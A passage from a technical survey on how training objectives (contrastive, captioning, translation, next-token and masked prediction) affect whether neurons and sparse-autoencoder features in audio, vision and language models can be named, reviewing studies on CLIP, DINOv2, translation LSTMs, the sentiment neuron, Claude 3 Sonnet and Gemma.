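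A neuron counted as uninterpretable if too few of the captions for its top clips shared a theme. The share of uninterpretable neurons fell from the early to the late layers in AST, while in frozen BEATs it stayed about the same throughout. Training all of BEATs on labels reduced the share in the deeper layers. The comparison between the two versions of BEATs is the most informative because they had the same architecture and initial training.

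The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that mattered. For each of 50 everyday sounds, they removed all neurons whose description mentioned it and measured the drop in the model's confidence:

| Model | Drop for the named sound | Average drop for other sounds |
|---|---|---|
| AST | 10.73 | 6.83 |
| BEATs, all layers trained on labels | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| BEATs, frozen | 0.65 | 0.55 |

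The procedure removed an average of about 2,700 to 2,900 neurons per sound. Removing 3,000 random neurons affected the named sound and the others about equally in all three models. So in AST and the BEATs model trained on labels, the descriptions picked out neurons that mattered more for the named sound. The descriptions hardly did this in frozen BEATs, either because each sound is spread over many neurons or because the descriptions were poor.

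The labels and the test clips came from the same collection of 50 sound classes. Neurons trained to separate those classes therefore have an advantage on a test for shared themes in those clips, and frozen BEATs might look more readable on a wider range of recordings.

### CLIP's multimodal neurons

CLIP applies a contrastive loss to images and text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the last convolutional layer of its image network. One neuron responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to images of the written word "spider". In an older image classifier, a neuron that detected faces in photographs hardly responded to drawings or text. Other neurons in CLIP respond to countries, emotions, holidays or brands. A neuron for yellow also responds to images of the words "banana" and "lemon".

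Goh and colleagues argue that writing captions for pictures on the internet requires cultural knowledge. Matching a photograph of a politician with its caption is easier for a model that recognizes the politician, however the picture shows them. Similar captions can also connect a photograph of Spider-Man with a drawing of him, which augmentations of a single photograph would never do.

These names are only approximate. To test a neuron for Donald Trump, the researchers labeled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Among images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. The label "Trump" fits the strongest activations well, but a complete description would also include people and symbols that often appear with him.

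Many other features have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognize with combinations of neurons. OpenAI's research summary, *multimodal neurons*, says that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers could find neither a neuron for the city nor a simple combination of meaningful neurons that represents it. They suspect that the information is encoded along a direction or in some more complicated form.

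Combining pictures and words in one neuron also causes errors. CLIP's finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so the researchers made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding the string to the picture. Readable features can help people find the cause of such mistakes, though they don't make a model reliable.

Goh and colleagues checked 50 of CLIP's neurons and considered 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with recognizable parts and 6% uninterpretable. With such a small sample, the interpretable share could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Human raters accepted a short phrase for the same share of AlexNet neurons, 76%. The two studies used different procedures, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that language increased the share of nameable neurons. However, CLIP's neurons do seem to represent a new kind of thing.

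### CLIP and DINOv2

To find out whether language made the difference, researchers can compare CLIP with a strong model trained only on images, usually DINOv2. DINOv2 learns by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on other views of the same image. This isn't strictly contrastive, because the network doesn't have to pick out a match from a set of unrelated images.

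In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on each model's activations for ImageNet photographs. To find a feature, they selected parts of a few example images, added up each SAE entry's activation over those parts, and took the entries with the highest totals. They then looked at the ImageNet images that most activated each of those entries.

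One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and Copacabana's pavement pattern, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The best candidate for a matching feature in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature in DINOv2 didn't respond reliably to all of these, and the images that activated it most didn't show crashes.

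Stevens and colleagues conclude that language supervision led CLIP to learn more abstract concepts. However, they chose these examples by hand and did not count each model's abstract features. DINOv2's SAE may have split a concept among several entries, which this search would miss. CLIP's training images also differed from DINOv2's and may have included more flags, landmarks and cartoons.

DINOv2 has features that people can name. Switching off one for sand led a simple classifier, which labels each part of an image, to relabel the sandy areas as "earth, ground" or "water", while the other labels hardly changed. In a similar test on CLIP, switching off a feature for blue feathers changed the prediction for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In both tests, the change matched the feature's name. The models may differ in how abstract their features are, rather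 than in whether people can name them.

Looking at the most active parts of an image can also suggest the wrong name for a feature. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out that a "dog" feature in CLIP might depend on the whole animal or only on its fur. To distinguish these cases, they made two crops of an image, offset by one patch (the small square that a vision transformer treats as a unit), and compared a feature's activity on the patches that both crops shared. Some features stayed in place, but others moved to different patches even though the pixels were the same. This suggests that the features that moved depend on the wider scene, so their most active patches may not show what they track.

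Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, controlled for differences in data by training CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, from scratch with the same architecture, the same 10 million images and the same number of passes. Only CLIP received captions. Simple classifiers trained on the two models' representations had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but those trained on CLIP's were much better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%).

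Liu and colleagues then searched for pairs of images whose representations were very similar in one model (cosine similarity above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). CLIP tended to group images that showed the same type of object or contained the same text, while DINO tended to group images with similar colors or styles. This agrees with the SAE study and shows that the contrast can arise without a difference in training images. However, the experiment compared whole representations, so it doesn't show whether CLIP's individual features are easier to name or whether they occupy fewer neurons.

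### Language or contrast?

Even the controlled experiment changed two things at once, because CLIP uses captions and a contrastive loss, while DINO uses neither. SimCLR and MoCo use a contrastive loss without language, and they can produce anywhere from very few concept detectors to a great many. Testing a model that learns from language without a contrastive loss would help complete the comparison.

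Features like CLIP's may not need a contrastive loss. Goh and colleagues had access to an early version of CLIP that learned by language modeling, predicting text one token at a time. Its features seemed "pretty similar" to those of the contrastive version, but they gave no measurements. The ResNet-18 trained to produce captions also developed many object detectors without a contrastive loss. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that even transformers pretrained only on text contain neurons that respond to particular image content, and that changing these neurons can remove concepts from image captions. The exact form of the contrastive loss may also matter little. When Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's loss with a version that judges each image and caption separately as a match or not, the average score of a vision-language model built on it fell only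 from 41.4% to 40.8%. But this score measures how useful the features are for answering questions, not how readable they are.

This evidence makes it likely that language, more than contrast, produces features such as those for countries and public figures. It supports the broader claim, that language makes a model's features easier to name overall, much less strongly. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested people on neurons, they did about equally well on a ResNet-50 trained on labels and one trained on captions.

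A newer test gives mixed results. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted automated naming to images. They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a model caption every square. A language model then described each SAE feature from the captions, and the researchers scored each description by simulation, as in the earlier work on text. These scores avoid the artifact that made VideoMAE look more readable than DINOv2.

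They tested DINOv2, a vision transformer (ViT) trained on class labels, and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that uses the modified loss just described. Averaging their scores over three sets of images gives:

| Type of SAE | SigLIP (captions) | DINOv2 (images only) | ViT (class labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active entries | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
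| Matching pursuit, which selects entries one at a time | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

SigLIP's features score highest with the standard SAE and lowest with matching pursuit, so the ranking of the training objectives depends on the tool. The models also had different training data. Chiaburu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their scores and human performance, but they had only 14 usable images.

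The test may also miss the features that language is most likely to add, because the researchers asked the captioning model to describe only textures, shapes and colors in each square. A feature for sand or blue feathers could do well, but a feature for Brazil would probably do badly, because the captions would describe the country's flag as a green and yellow rectangle without naming the country.

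## Translation compared with language modeling

Training objectives are simpler to compare in text models than in image models, because a language model can train on one half of the sentence pairs used for translation. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The translation models turned English into French, French into English and German into English, while the language models predicted the next word in the source sentences from the same collections. The paper then examined how widely each kind of model spreads information about grammar and meaning over its neurons.

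### Ranking neurons with an elastic-net probe

Dalvi and colleagues recorded activations on 20,000 sentences in which software had tagged every word, for example as a noun or a verb. They trained a linear probe to predict each word's tag from the activations, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $l_i$ is the tag of word $x_i$, and $\theta$ contains one weight for each pair of neuron and tag. The first penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, pushes many weights to zero and so singles out individual neurons. The second, on their squares, tends to spread weight across neurons that carry the same signal. If two neurons always have the same activation, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the same prediction and the same sum of absolute values, but the squares add up to 4 for (2, 0) and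 2 for (1, 1). Statisticians call this combination of penalties an elastic net.

The method ranks neurons by the sizes of their weights. For each tag, it picks the neurons with the largest weights until they make up a given share of the tag's total weight, then raises the share step by step. Neurons picked earlier rank higher. Suppose the weights on four neurons have sizes 6, 3, 1 and 0 for "noun" and 0, 1, 2 and 7 for "verb". At a share of 50%, the method picks neuron 1 for nouns and neuron 4 for verbs. At 80%, it adds neuron 2 for nouns and neuron 3 for verbs.

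Weights can be a misleading measure of importance, because a neuron whose activations vary twice as much needs only half the weight to have the same influence. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) notes that variance differs greatly between layers and mentions rescaling the neurons first as a remedy.

### Does translation spread information more widely?

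To see how unevenly the information was distributed, Dalvi and colleagues trained new probes on only the top or bottom 10% of neurons. These were the accuracies, in percent:

| Tags | Translation, top 10% | Translation, bottom 10% | Gap | Language model, top 10% | Language model, bottom 10% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French parts of speech | 88.4 | 72.1 | 16.3 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 21.9 |
| English parts of speech | 89.1 | 80.6 | 8.5 | 85.8 | 62.4 | 23.4 |
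| English semantic tags | 85.6 | 73.4 | 12.2 | 78.9 | 67.8 | 11.1 |
| German parts of speech | 91.4 | 77.1 | 14.3 | 87.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| Average | 88.6 | 75.8 | 12.8 | 83.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 |

If a few neurons carry most of the information, the top neurons should do much better than the bottom ones. The average gap was twice as large for language models as for translation models, so Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information across more neurons.

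German accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the averages are 12.3 points for translation and 18.8 for language modeling. The German result also depends heavily on the cut-off. When the probe could use the bottom 15% of the language model's neurons instead of the bottom 10%, its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 67.0%. For English semantic tags, the gap was slightly larger in the translation model.

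The percentages also probably represent different numbers of neurons in the two models. Fifty neurons made up 2.5% of the translation encoder (the part that reads the source sentence), so it had about 2,000. It read each sentence in both directions, while the language model read only forward and, with similar settings, would have had about 1,000. The top 10% would then be 200 neurons in the translation encoder and 100 in the language model. Comparing 200 neurons from each model reverses the result for the tags in the table, with an average gap of 12.8 points for translation and 9.9 for language modeling. For finer grammatical tags in French and German, the language model's gap remains larger, at 7.6 points against 5.8. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because 200 neurons are about a tenth of the translation encoder but a fifth of the language model. Still, the original result seems to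 depend on whether one compares equal percentages or equal numbers of neurons.

A second test in the same paper suggests the opposite. Dalvi and colleagues kept the original probe and set all but the top 10% of neurons to zero, without retraining. On English parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 69.8% for the translation model and 54.2% for the language model. The translation model also did better on the other three sets of tags in the table, which would suggest that its information is more concentrated, but the language model did better on the finer grammatical tags. With about 200 neurons in each model, the averages for the four main sets are close, at 62.6% for translation and 66.1% for language modeling.

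Reading direction is another problem, as Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge. The language model reads only forward, so it can't use the words that follow, which often show whether a word such as "work" is a noun or a verb. The effect on the probe results might therefore come from the architecture rather than the objective.

It is also unclear how much grammar the probes found. A baseline assigned each word its most frequent tag and gave unknown words the most frequent tag overall. It reached 92.8% on French parts of speech, compared with 93.2% for the translation model's probe and 92.4% for the language model's. On the finer French tags, the translation model's probe also fell below the baseline, at 88.0% against 89.5%. A probe could reach scores like these mostly by recognizing words. If so, the ranking would show where the model stores word identity.

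In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) identify a more general problem with using a probe both to rank neurons and to test the ranking. They tested several rankings on a multilingual version of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. With small sets of neurons, a linear probe did better with another method's ranking than with its own. In just over half of the 156 cases they examined, one type of probe did better with randomly chosen or deliberately bad neurons than another type did with the neurons it ranked highest. A larger gap in one model may therefore come from a better ranking or from a better match between the probe and the data.

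Taken together, these problems leave little support for the claim that translation spreads information more. The experiments don't establish the opposite either.

### Translation neurons with names

Some neurons in the translation models are fairly easy to label. In an English–French model, Dalvi and colleagues found one neuron for months, one for numbers and one for negation. The ten words that most activated the negation neuron included "no", "nothing" and "neither", but also "appeal". The month neuron's list included "presidential". Another neuron's activation was strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end.

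A couple of neurons carried most of the information about months, while nouns, verbs and adjectives involved several dozen. Dalvi and colleagues counted these neurons only in the translation models, so the counts don't show whether translation or language modeling concentrates information in fewer neurons. Sajjad and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons for word position, quotation marks and brackets in recurrent language models, so networks can develop at least some neurons of this kind without being trained to translate.

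Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They trained three LSTMs to translate English into each of five languages, and three autoencoders that only had to reproduce the English sentence.

One neuron in an English–Arabic model responded positively to present-tense verbs and negatively to past-tense ones, including irregular verbs such as "held". It also responded weakly to nouns such as "videos", presumably because of the final "s". The researchers then looked for neurons in the other models whose activations rose and fell with this one:

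| What the other model produced | Strongest correlation, ignoring sign, in each model |
|---|---|
| French | 0.69, 0.58, 0.48 |
| Arabic | 0.66, 0.57 |
| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 |
| Chinese | 0.51, 0.30, 0.18 |
| Russian | 0.50, 0.39, 0.29 |
| English copy | 0.33, 0.19, 0.03 |

All these models read English and had the same architecture, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the task than the one with language models. Translating into French requires choosing a verb tense, but a network can copy "held" without representing that it is past tense. Chinese verbs usually don't mark tense, and the Chinese models had somewhat weaker matches than the French ones, though not clearly weaker than the Russian ones. The autoencoders may still have represented tense across many neurons, which this comparison would miss.

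To check that the models used these neurons, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, then set selected neurons to new values before the model produced its translation. They counted a change as a success if the translated word had the desired property.

| Change, English to Spanish | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
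| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | up to 37% |
| Gender | 5 | up to 21% |

For example, changing a tense neuron in an English–French model turned *a appuyé* ("supported") into *appuie* ("supports") without changing the rest of the sentence. At the best success rates, BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation matches a reference, fell by about 2 points. Many failed attempts erased the tense instead of changing it. In 42% of attempts to turn the present into the past, the English verb no longer matched any word with a past or present tense.

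Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender were harder to control because more neurons encode them. Spanish grammar could also be part of the reason. A verb has both past and present forms, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so changing the gender may require a different word. In one successful case, the model replaced the feminine *partes* ("parties") with the masculine *partidos*, which usually means political parties. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a feature is spread across many neurons.

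The tense experiments provide good evidence that a translation model can have localized, nameable neurons that affect its output. Without a matching experiment on language models, these results don't show that translation produces more such neurons than language modeling does.

### What information each objective preserves

Other studies control the data and architecture better but only measure whether information is present. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs with several objectives on the same English–German collection, then trained probes to predict 1,327 types of detailed grammatical tags. The table gives the best layer's accuracy after training on 5 million sentences.

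| Training task | Accuracy with all probe data | Accuracy with 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling, both directions | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| Translation | 92.2% | 81.2% |
| Predicting neighboring sentences | 88.6% | 75.1% |
| Language modeling, forward only | 84.0% | 74.3% |
| Copying the input | 83.7% | 68.7% |
| None (random weights) | 85.4% | 62.0% |

With all the probe data, adding a second language model that reads backward raised accuracy by 8.6 points. Translation and the two-way language model differed by only 0.4 points. Forward-only language models scored below translation, so the paper's title is true only of language models that read in both directions. This also strengthens the suspicion that reading direction affected Dalvi and colleagues' results.

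The untrained network did surprisingly well because its activations preserve the identities of nearby words. With enough examples, a probe can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes only 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than every trained one.

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about linguistic properties?*, tried much stranger objectives. They trained BERT models on the same text and changed only what the models had to predict. They then tested nine properties, such as tense and whether the subject was singular. The averages over all nine, for the largest models, are:

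| What the model had to predict | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which words had been shuffled or replaced | 78.1% |
| The hidden word | 76.4% |
| The hidden word's first letter | 76.4% |
| A number from 0 to 4 calculated from the hidden word's letters | 76.1% |
| A random number from 0 to 4 | 67.3% |

Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the data and model size may matter more than the objective. But the first-letter and number tasks, though they seem meaningless to people, can reward much the same knowledge as ordinary word prediction. Both labels depend on the hidden word, so a model that can guess the word from its context can also work out the label. Random labels don't depend on the hidden word, and with them accuracy fell by about 9 points in the largest model but only 1.5 in the smallest.

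None of these scores measures whether a feature is localized in individual neurons, because the probes use all the neurons in a representation at once. Two objectives can get the same score even if only one produces a neuron that clearly tracks tense.

The objective can still have a large effect on a network's representations as a whole. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained networks with the same architecture, data and starting weights on translation, forward language modeling and filling in hidden words. Changing the objective altered the representations much more than changing the random starting weights did. Translation and filling in hidden words produced representations more similar to each other than to those from forward language modeling, perhaps because both objectives use the whole sentence and focus on the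 current word.

The translation encoder kept most information about the current word through its last layer. In the model trained to fill in hidden words, this information declined and then recovered in the top layers. The language model gradually lost it and formed a prediction of the next word instead. Naming scores that depend only on a feature's inputs could therefore understate how readable a language model's late layers are. Voita and colleagues compared whole layers using a measure that ignores linear changes such as rotation, so they didn't test whether the features occupied different numbers of neurons.

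### Newer models

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied the elastic-net method to BERT and XLNet, which have the same number of layers and neurons. XLNet predicts words one at a time in varying orders. In both models, a probe needed about 400 of the 9,984 neurons to identify parts of speech almost as well as it did with all of them. In XLNet, each of these neurons tended to specialize in one part-of-speech tag, while in BERT they were more often useful for several. This suggests that the training objective can change how specialized neurons are without changing how many a task needs. However, when the researchers kept a random 20% of neurons without retraining the probe, accuracy was 58% for XLNet and 28% for BERT, which would suggest that information is more spread out across XLNet's neurons.

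There seems to be little newer work on neurons or SAE features in models trained only to translate. Recent SAE studies instead examine translation and multilingual writing in general language models. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, studies Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched a small Gemma model for SAE features that were active in at least 60% of translation prompts. They narrowed 1,004 candidates to 45 whose effects on the model pointed in nearly the same direction.

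Amplifying one of these features reduced the share of unfaithful English–Chinese translations, including answers in the wrong language, from 19.2% to 10.4%. This also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the researchers had found the feature using only Chinese. The feature seems to make the model start translating. A general language model needs to detect when a prompt calls for translation, but a model that only translates has little need for such a feature.

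## What next-token prediction produces inside language models

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes perhaps the best-known readable neuron in a language model. The model, which predates transformers, was trained to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. The neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training text had no sentiment labels. Newer language models have essentially the same objective, but few of their neurons are this easy to interpret.

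### The sentiment neuron

The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 neurons. It read text one byte at a time (in English, usually one character) and gave a probability to every possible next byte. It trained on 82 million reviews, and one pass through them took a month.

Radford and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, with a penalty on absolute weights, to separate positive from negative reviews using the network's activations. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) says they noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few neurons, which led them to the sentiment neuron. On film reviews from IMDB, a cut-off on this neuron alone was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons. One neuron was therefore almost enough, though other neurons may have carried the same information.

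Fixing the neuron's value at 1 made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write negative ones. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, possibly because the training text had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Sentiment is worth tracking because it changes the probabilities of many later words. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, and that the next word after "The quality is" is always "great" or "terrible". In positive reviews it is "great" 90% of the time, and in negative reviews 10%. A network that ignores sentiment can do no better than give each word a probability of 50%, which costs 1 bit on average. A network that tracks sentiment has an average loss of

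$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

It saves about half a bit, and it can make similar savings many times in one review.

This explains why the network represents sentiment, but not why it does so with one neuron, which Radford and colleagues call an open question. They suggest that the LSTM's gates, which multiply each neuron's value separately, may encourage features to line up with neurons. If so, the single sentiment neuron is partly due to the architecture.

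The training text mattered too. Radford and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a model trained on books to preserve the exact sentiment of a product review. Their network did less well on Yelp's reviews of businesses, where accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labeled examples grew 10,000-fold. They attribute this partly to concepts such as hospitality, which product reviews rarely mention.

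At the time, OpenAI expected readable features like this to be a general property of certain large networks that predict the next step of their input. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025), an analysis of the same neuron, recommends caution in interpreting single neurons. Researchers have kept finding neurons that are easy to label, such as the French neurons in Pythia, but most neurons in large transformers are harder to describe.

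### Why rare features matter

A feature that saves $b$ bits on a share $p$ of all words lowers the average loss by $pb$. Suppose that tracking sentiment saves half a bit on one word in 20, or 0.025 bits per word. A feature for a minor London borough might save 10 bits, but on only one word in ten million, or 0.000001 bits per word. It would take 25,000 features like this to lower the loss as much as tracking sentiment does. General text mentions an enormous number of rare topics like this borough, so next-token prediction rewards a model for tracking far more properties than it has neurons.

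As in the toy model of superposition, rare features interfere least when stored together, because they are seldom active at the same time. We should therefore expect many neurons in a general language model to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports that an SAE split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features.

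Predicting the next character and predicting the next token are the same task with different units of text, so the loss formula alone can't explain the contrast with the sentiment neuron. The training text also became much more varied, and transformers replaced LSTMs. Both changes may have made single-feature neurons rarer, and these examples don't show which mattered more.

### Neurons and dictionary features in Claude 3 Sonnet

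In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Sonnet had also been through post-training, so next-token prediction may not account for everything they found, though they say the method works on the base model too.

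Some of the features are quite abstract. One is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on other programming errors, such as division by zero. This feature is useful for next-token prediction because an error message usually follows faulty code in a record of a programming session. Amplifying the feature made the model produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model respond to faulty code with the result that the corrected code would have produced.

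The researchers then compared features from the SAEs with Sonnet's neurons:

| Test | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A random subset of features from the smallest SAE, and every neuron in earlier layers | For 82% of features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 |
| Human inspection | 50 random features and 50 random neurons | Neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded to several unrelated contexts |
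| Automated naming | 100 random features and 100 random neurons | Explanations predicted the features' activations better on average |
| Specificity, rated from 0 to 3 | Random features and random neurons from the previous layer | Features matched their descriptions more closely |

Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, did the automated naming and the specificity ratings. A rating of 0 meant the description had nothing to do with the text, and 3 meant it cleanly identified the part that activated the feature.

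All four results suggest that most nameable features in Sonnet are not confined to single neurons. The automated scores warrant some caution because SAEs can also get high naming scores on transformers with random weights. But a random transformer is unlikely to have a feature that recognizes errors in three programming languages and changes the output to match.

### Naming the neurons of feed-forward layers directly

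Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller advantage for SAEs. They studied feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The output of such a layer is

$$b + a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed vector of weights. Researchers describe this as a key-value memory. Each neuron's input weights act as a key that the current input may match, and the better the match, the more of the value $v_i$ the layer adds to its output. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, with activations and directions that it learned separately. Researchers can therefore apply tests designed for SAEs to the original neurons.

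Ye and colleagues did this with SAEBench, a set of automated tests, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia 70M. They also tested a version that kept only the ten most active neurons for each token, and a baseline with random weights. The table gives scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, then for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Features tested | Automated naming | Predicting known properties from a few features | Removing a misleading correlation |
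|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.17 / 0.22 |
| All neurons | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Random weights | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.05 |

The last test checks whether researchers can separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. SAEs did best on it, but Ye and colleagues found its scores highly unstable. They conclude that SAEs have only a limited advantage over the neurons.

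The naming scores look close partly because the random baseline is high. In Gemma, the SAE beat the baseline by 0.10 and the neurons by only 0.03. In Llama, the leads were 0.16 and 0.10. When the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons, the neurons recovered over 90% of the SAE's lead in both models. This suggests that much of the SAE's advantage in naming comes from leaving out weak activations rather than from finding better directions. But those ten neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs.

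One of the researchers also rated 50 features of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without being told where they came from. After seeing the ten texts that activated each feature most, the rater found a clear pattern for 14 of the neurons, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the features from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a feed-forward layer using a few active entries at a time. However, 16 of those 27 tracked only surface patterns such as a particular word. With one rater and 50 features per method, the difference between 14 and 15 is not meaningful. The more striking result is that about 70% of both the neurons and the SAE features had no clear pattern.

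This is hard to reconcile with the Sonnet results, but the two studies differ. The smallest Sonnet SAE had about a million features, while the Gemma 2 2B SAE had about 16,000. Templeton and colleagues took their features from the residual stream, which collects the output of many layers, while Ye and colleagues used the output of one feed-forward layer. An SAE may add more in a larger model, or it may need to be very large to add much.

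The studies agree that neurons and dictionary features are mostly different. Ye and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions of the transcoder's features and those of the neurons. For 66% of the transcoder's features, no neuron had a similarity above 0.3, and only 3.2% had a neuron with a similarity above 0.9. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated properties that the neurons mix together or had produced features that the layer doesn't use.

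### Small groups of neurons

A feature can also be spread over a small group of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They estimated each neuron's influence, kept the most influential ones, and replaced the others' activations with their averages. They then calculated

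$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is how far the model prefers the correct verb form to the incorrect one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all of them replaced. If the full model's preference is 5, the chosen neurons give 4.8 and replacing everything gives 0, faithfulness is 0.96.

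A circuit of about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, had a nearly perfect faithfulness score. A circuit of SAE features with similar faithfulness was no smaller. Circuits built from a feed-forward layer's outputs needed about 100 times as many coordinates as circuits built from the activations inside it. This fits the rotation argument, because the nonlinearity acts separately on each activation inside the layer but not on each output. A group of 200 neurons is still too large to be localized in the strict sense, and a neuron can be influential without having a clear meaning.

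Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, searched for groups without choosing a task in advance. They recorded a layer's activations on many tokens in a matrix $A$ and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature made from a limited set of neurons, and $Y$, which has no negative entries, records how strongly each feature contributes to each token. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it most, then wrote sentences that matched the description and neutral sentences. Across the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, over three quarters of the features responded more to the matching sentences than to the neutral ones. The features were about as good as those of published SAEs at detecting concepts and better at steering the model's output.

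The features for different days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Someone looking at a single core neuron could see that it responds to days of the week but not which day the model is representing.

### Left-to-right, masked and permuted prediction

Left-to-right prediction is only one way to learn from unlabeled text. BERT fills in hidden words instead. If $H$ is the set of hidden positions, its loss for this task is

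$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\mathbb{E} \sum_{t \in H} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \text{all words outside } H).$$

XLNet predicts words in a random order $\sigma$:

$$L_{\text{perm}} = -\mathbb{E} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(t-1)}).$$

Both objectives let a model use words on either side of the one it predicts. Durrani and colleagues compared these models with ELMo, a recurrent network, and T-ELMo, its transformer version, which predict text both forward and backward. For each model, they counted how many neurons a probe needed to come within half a percentage point of its accuracy with all the neurons:

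| Model | Prediction task | Total neurons | Parts of speech | Semantic tags | Phrase boundaries | Detailed grammatical roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Hidden words | 9,984 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| XLNet | Random order | 9,984 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| T-ELMo | Forward and backward | 7,168 | 430 | 716 | 860 | 2,365 |
| ELMo | Forward and backward | 3,072 | 368 | 307 | 983 | 1,014 |

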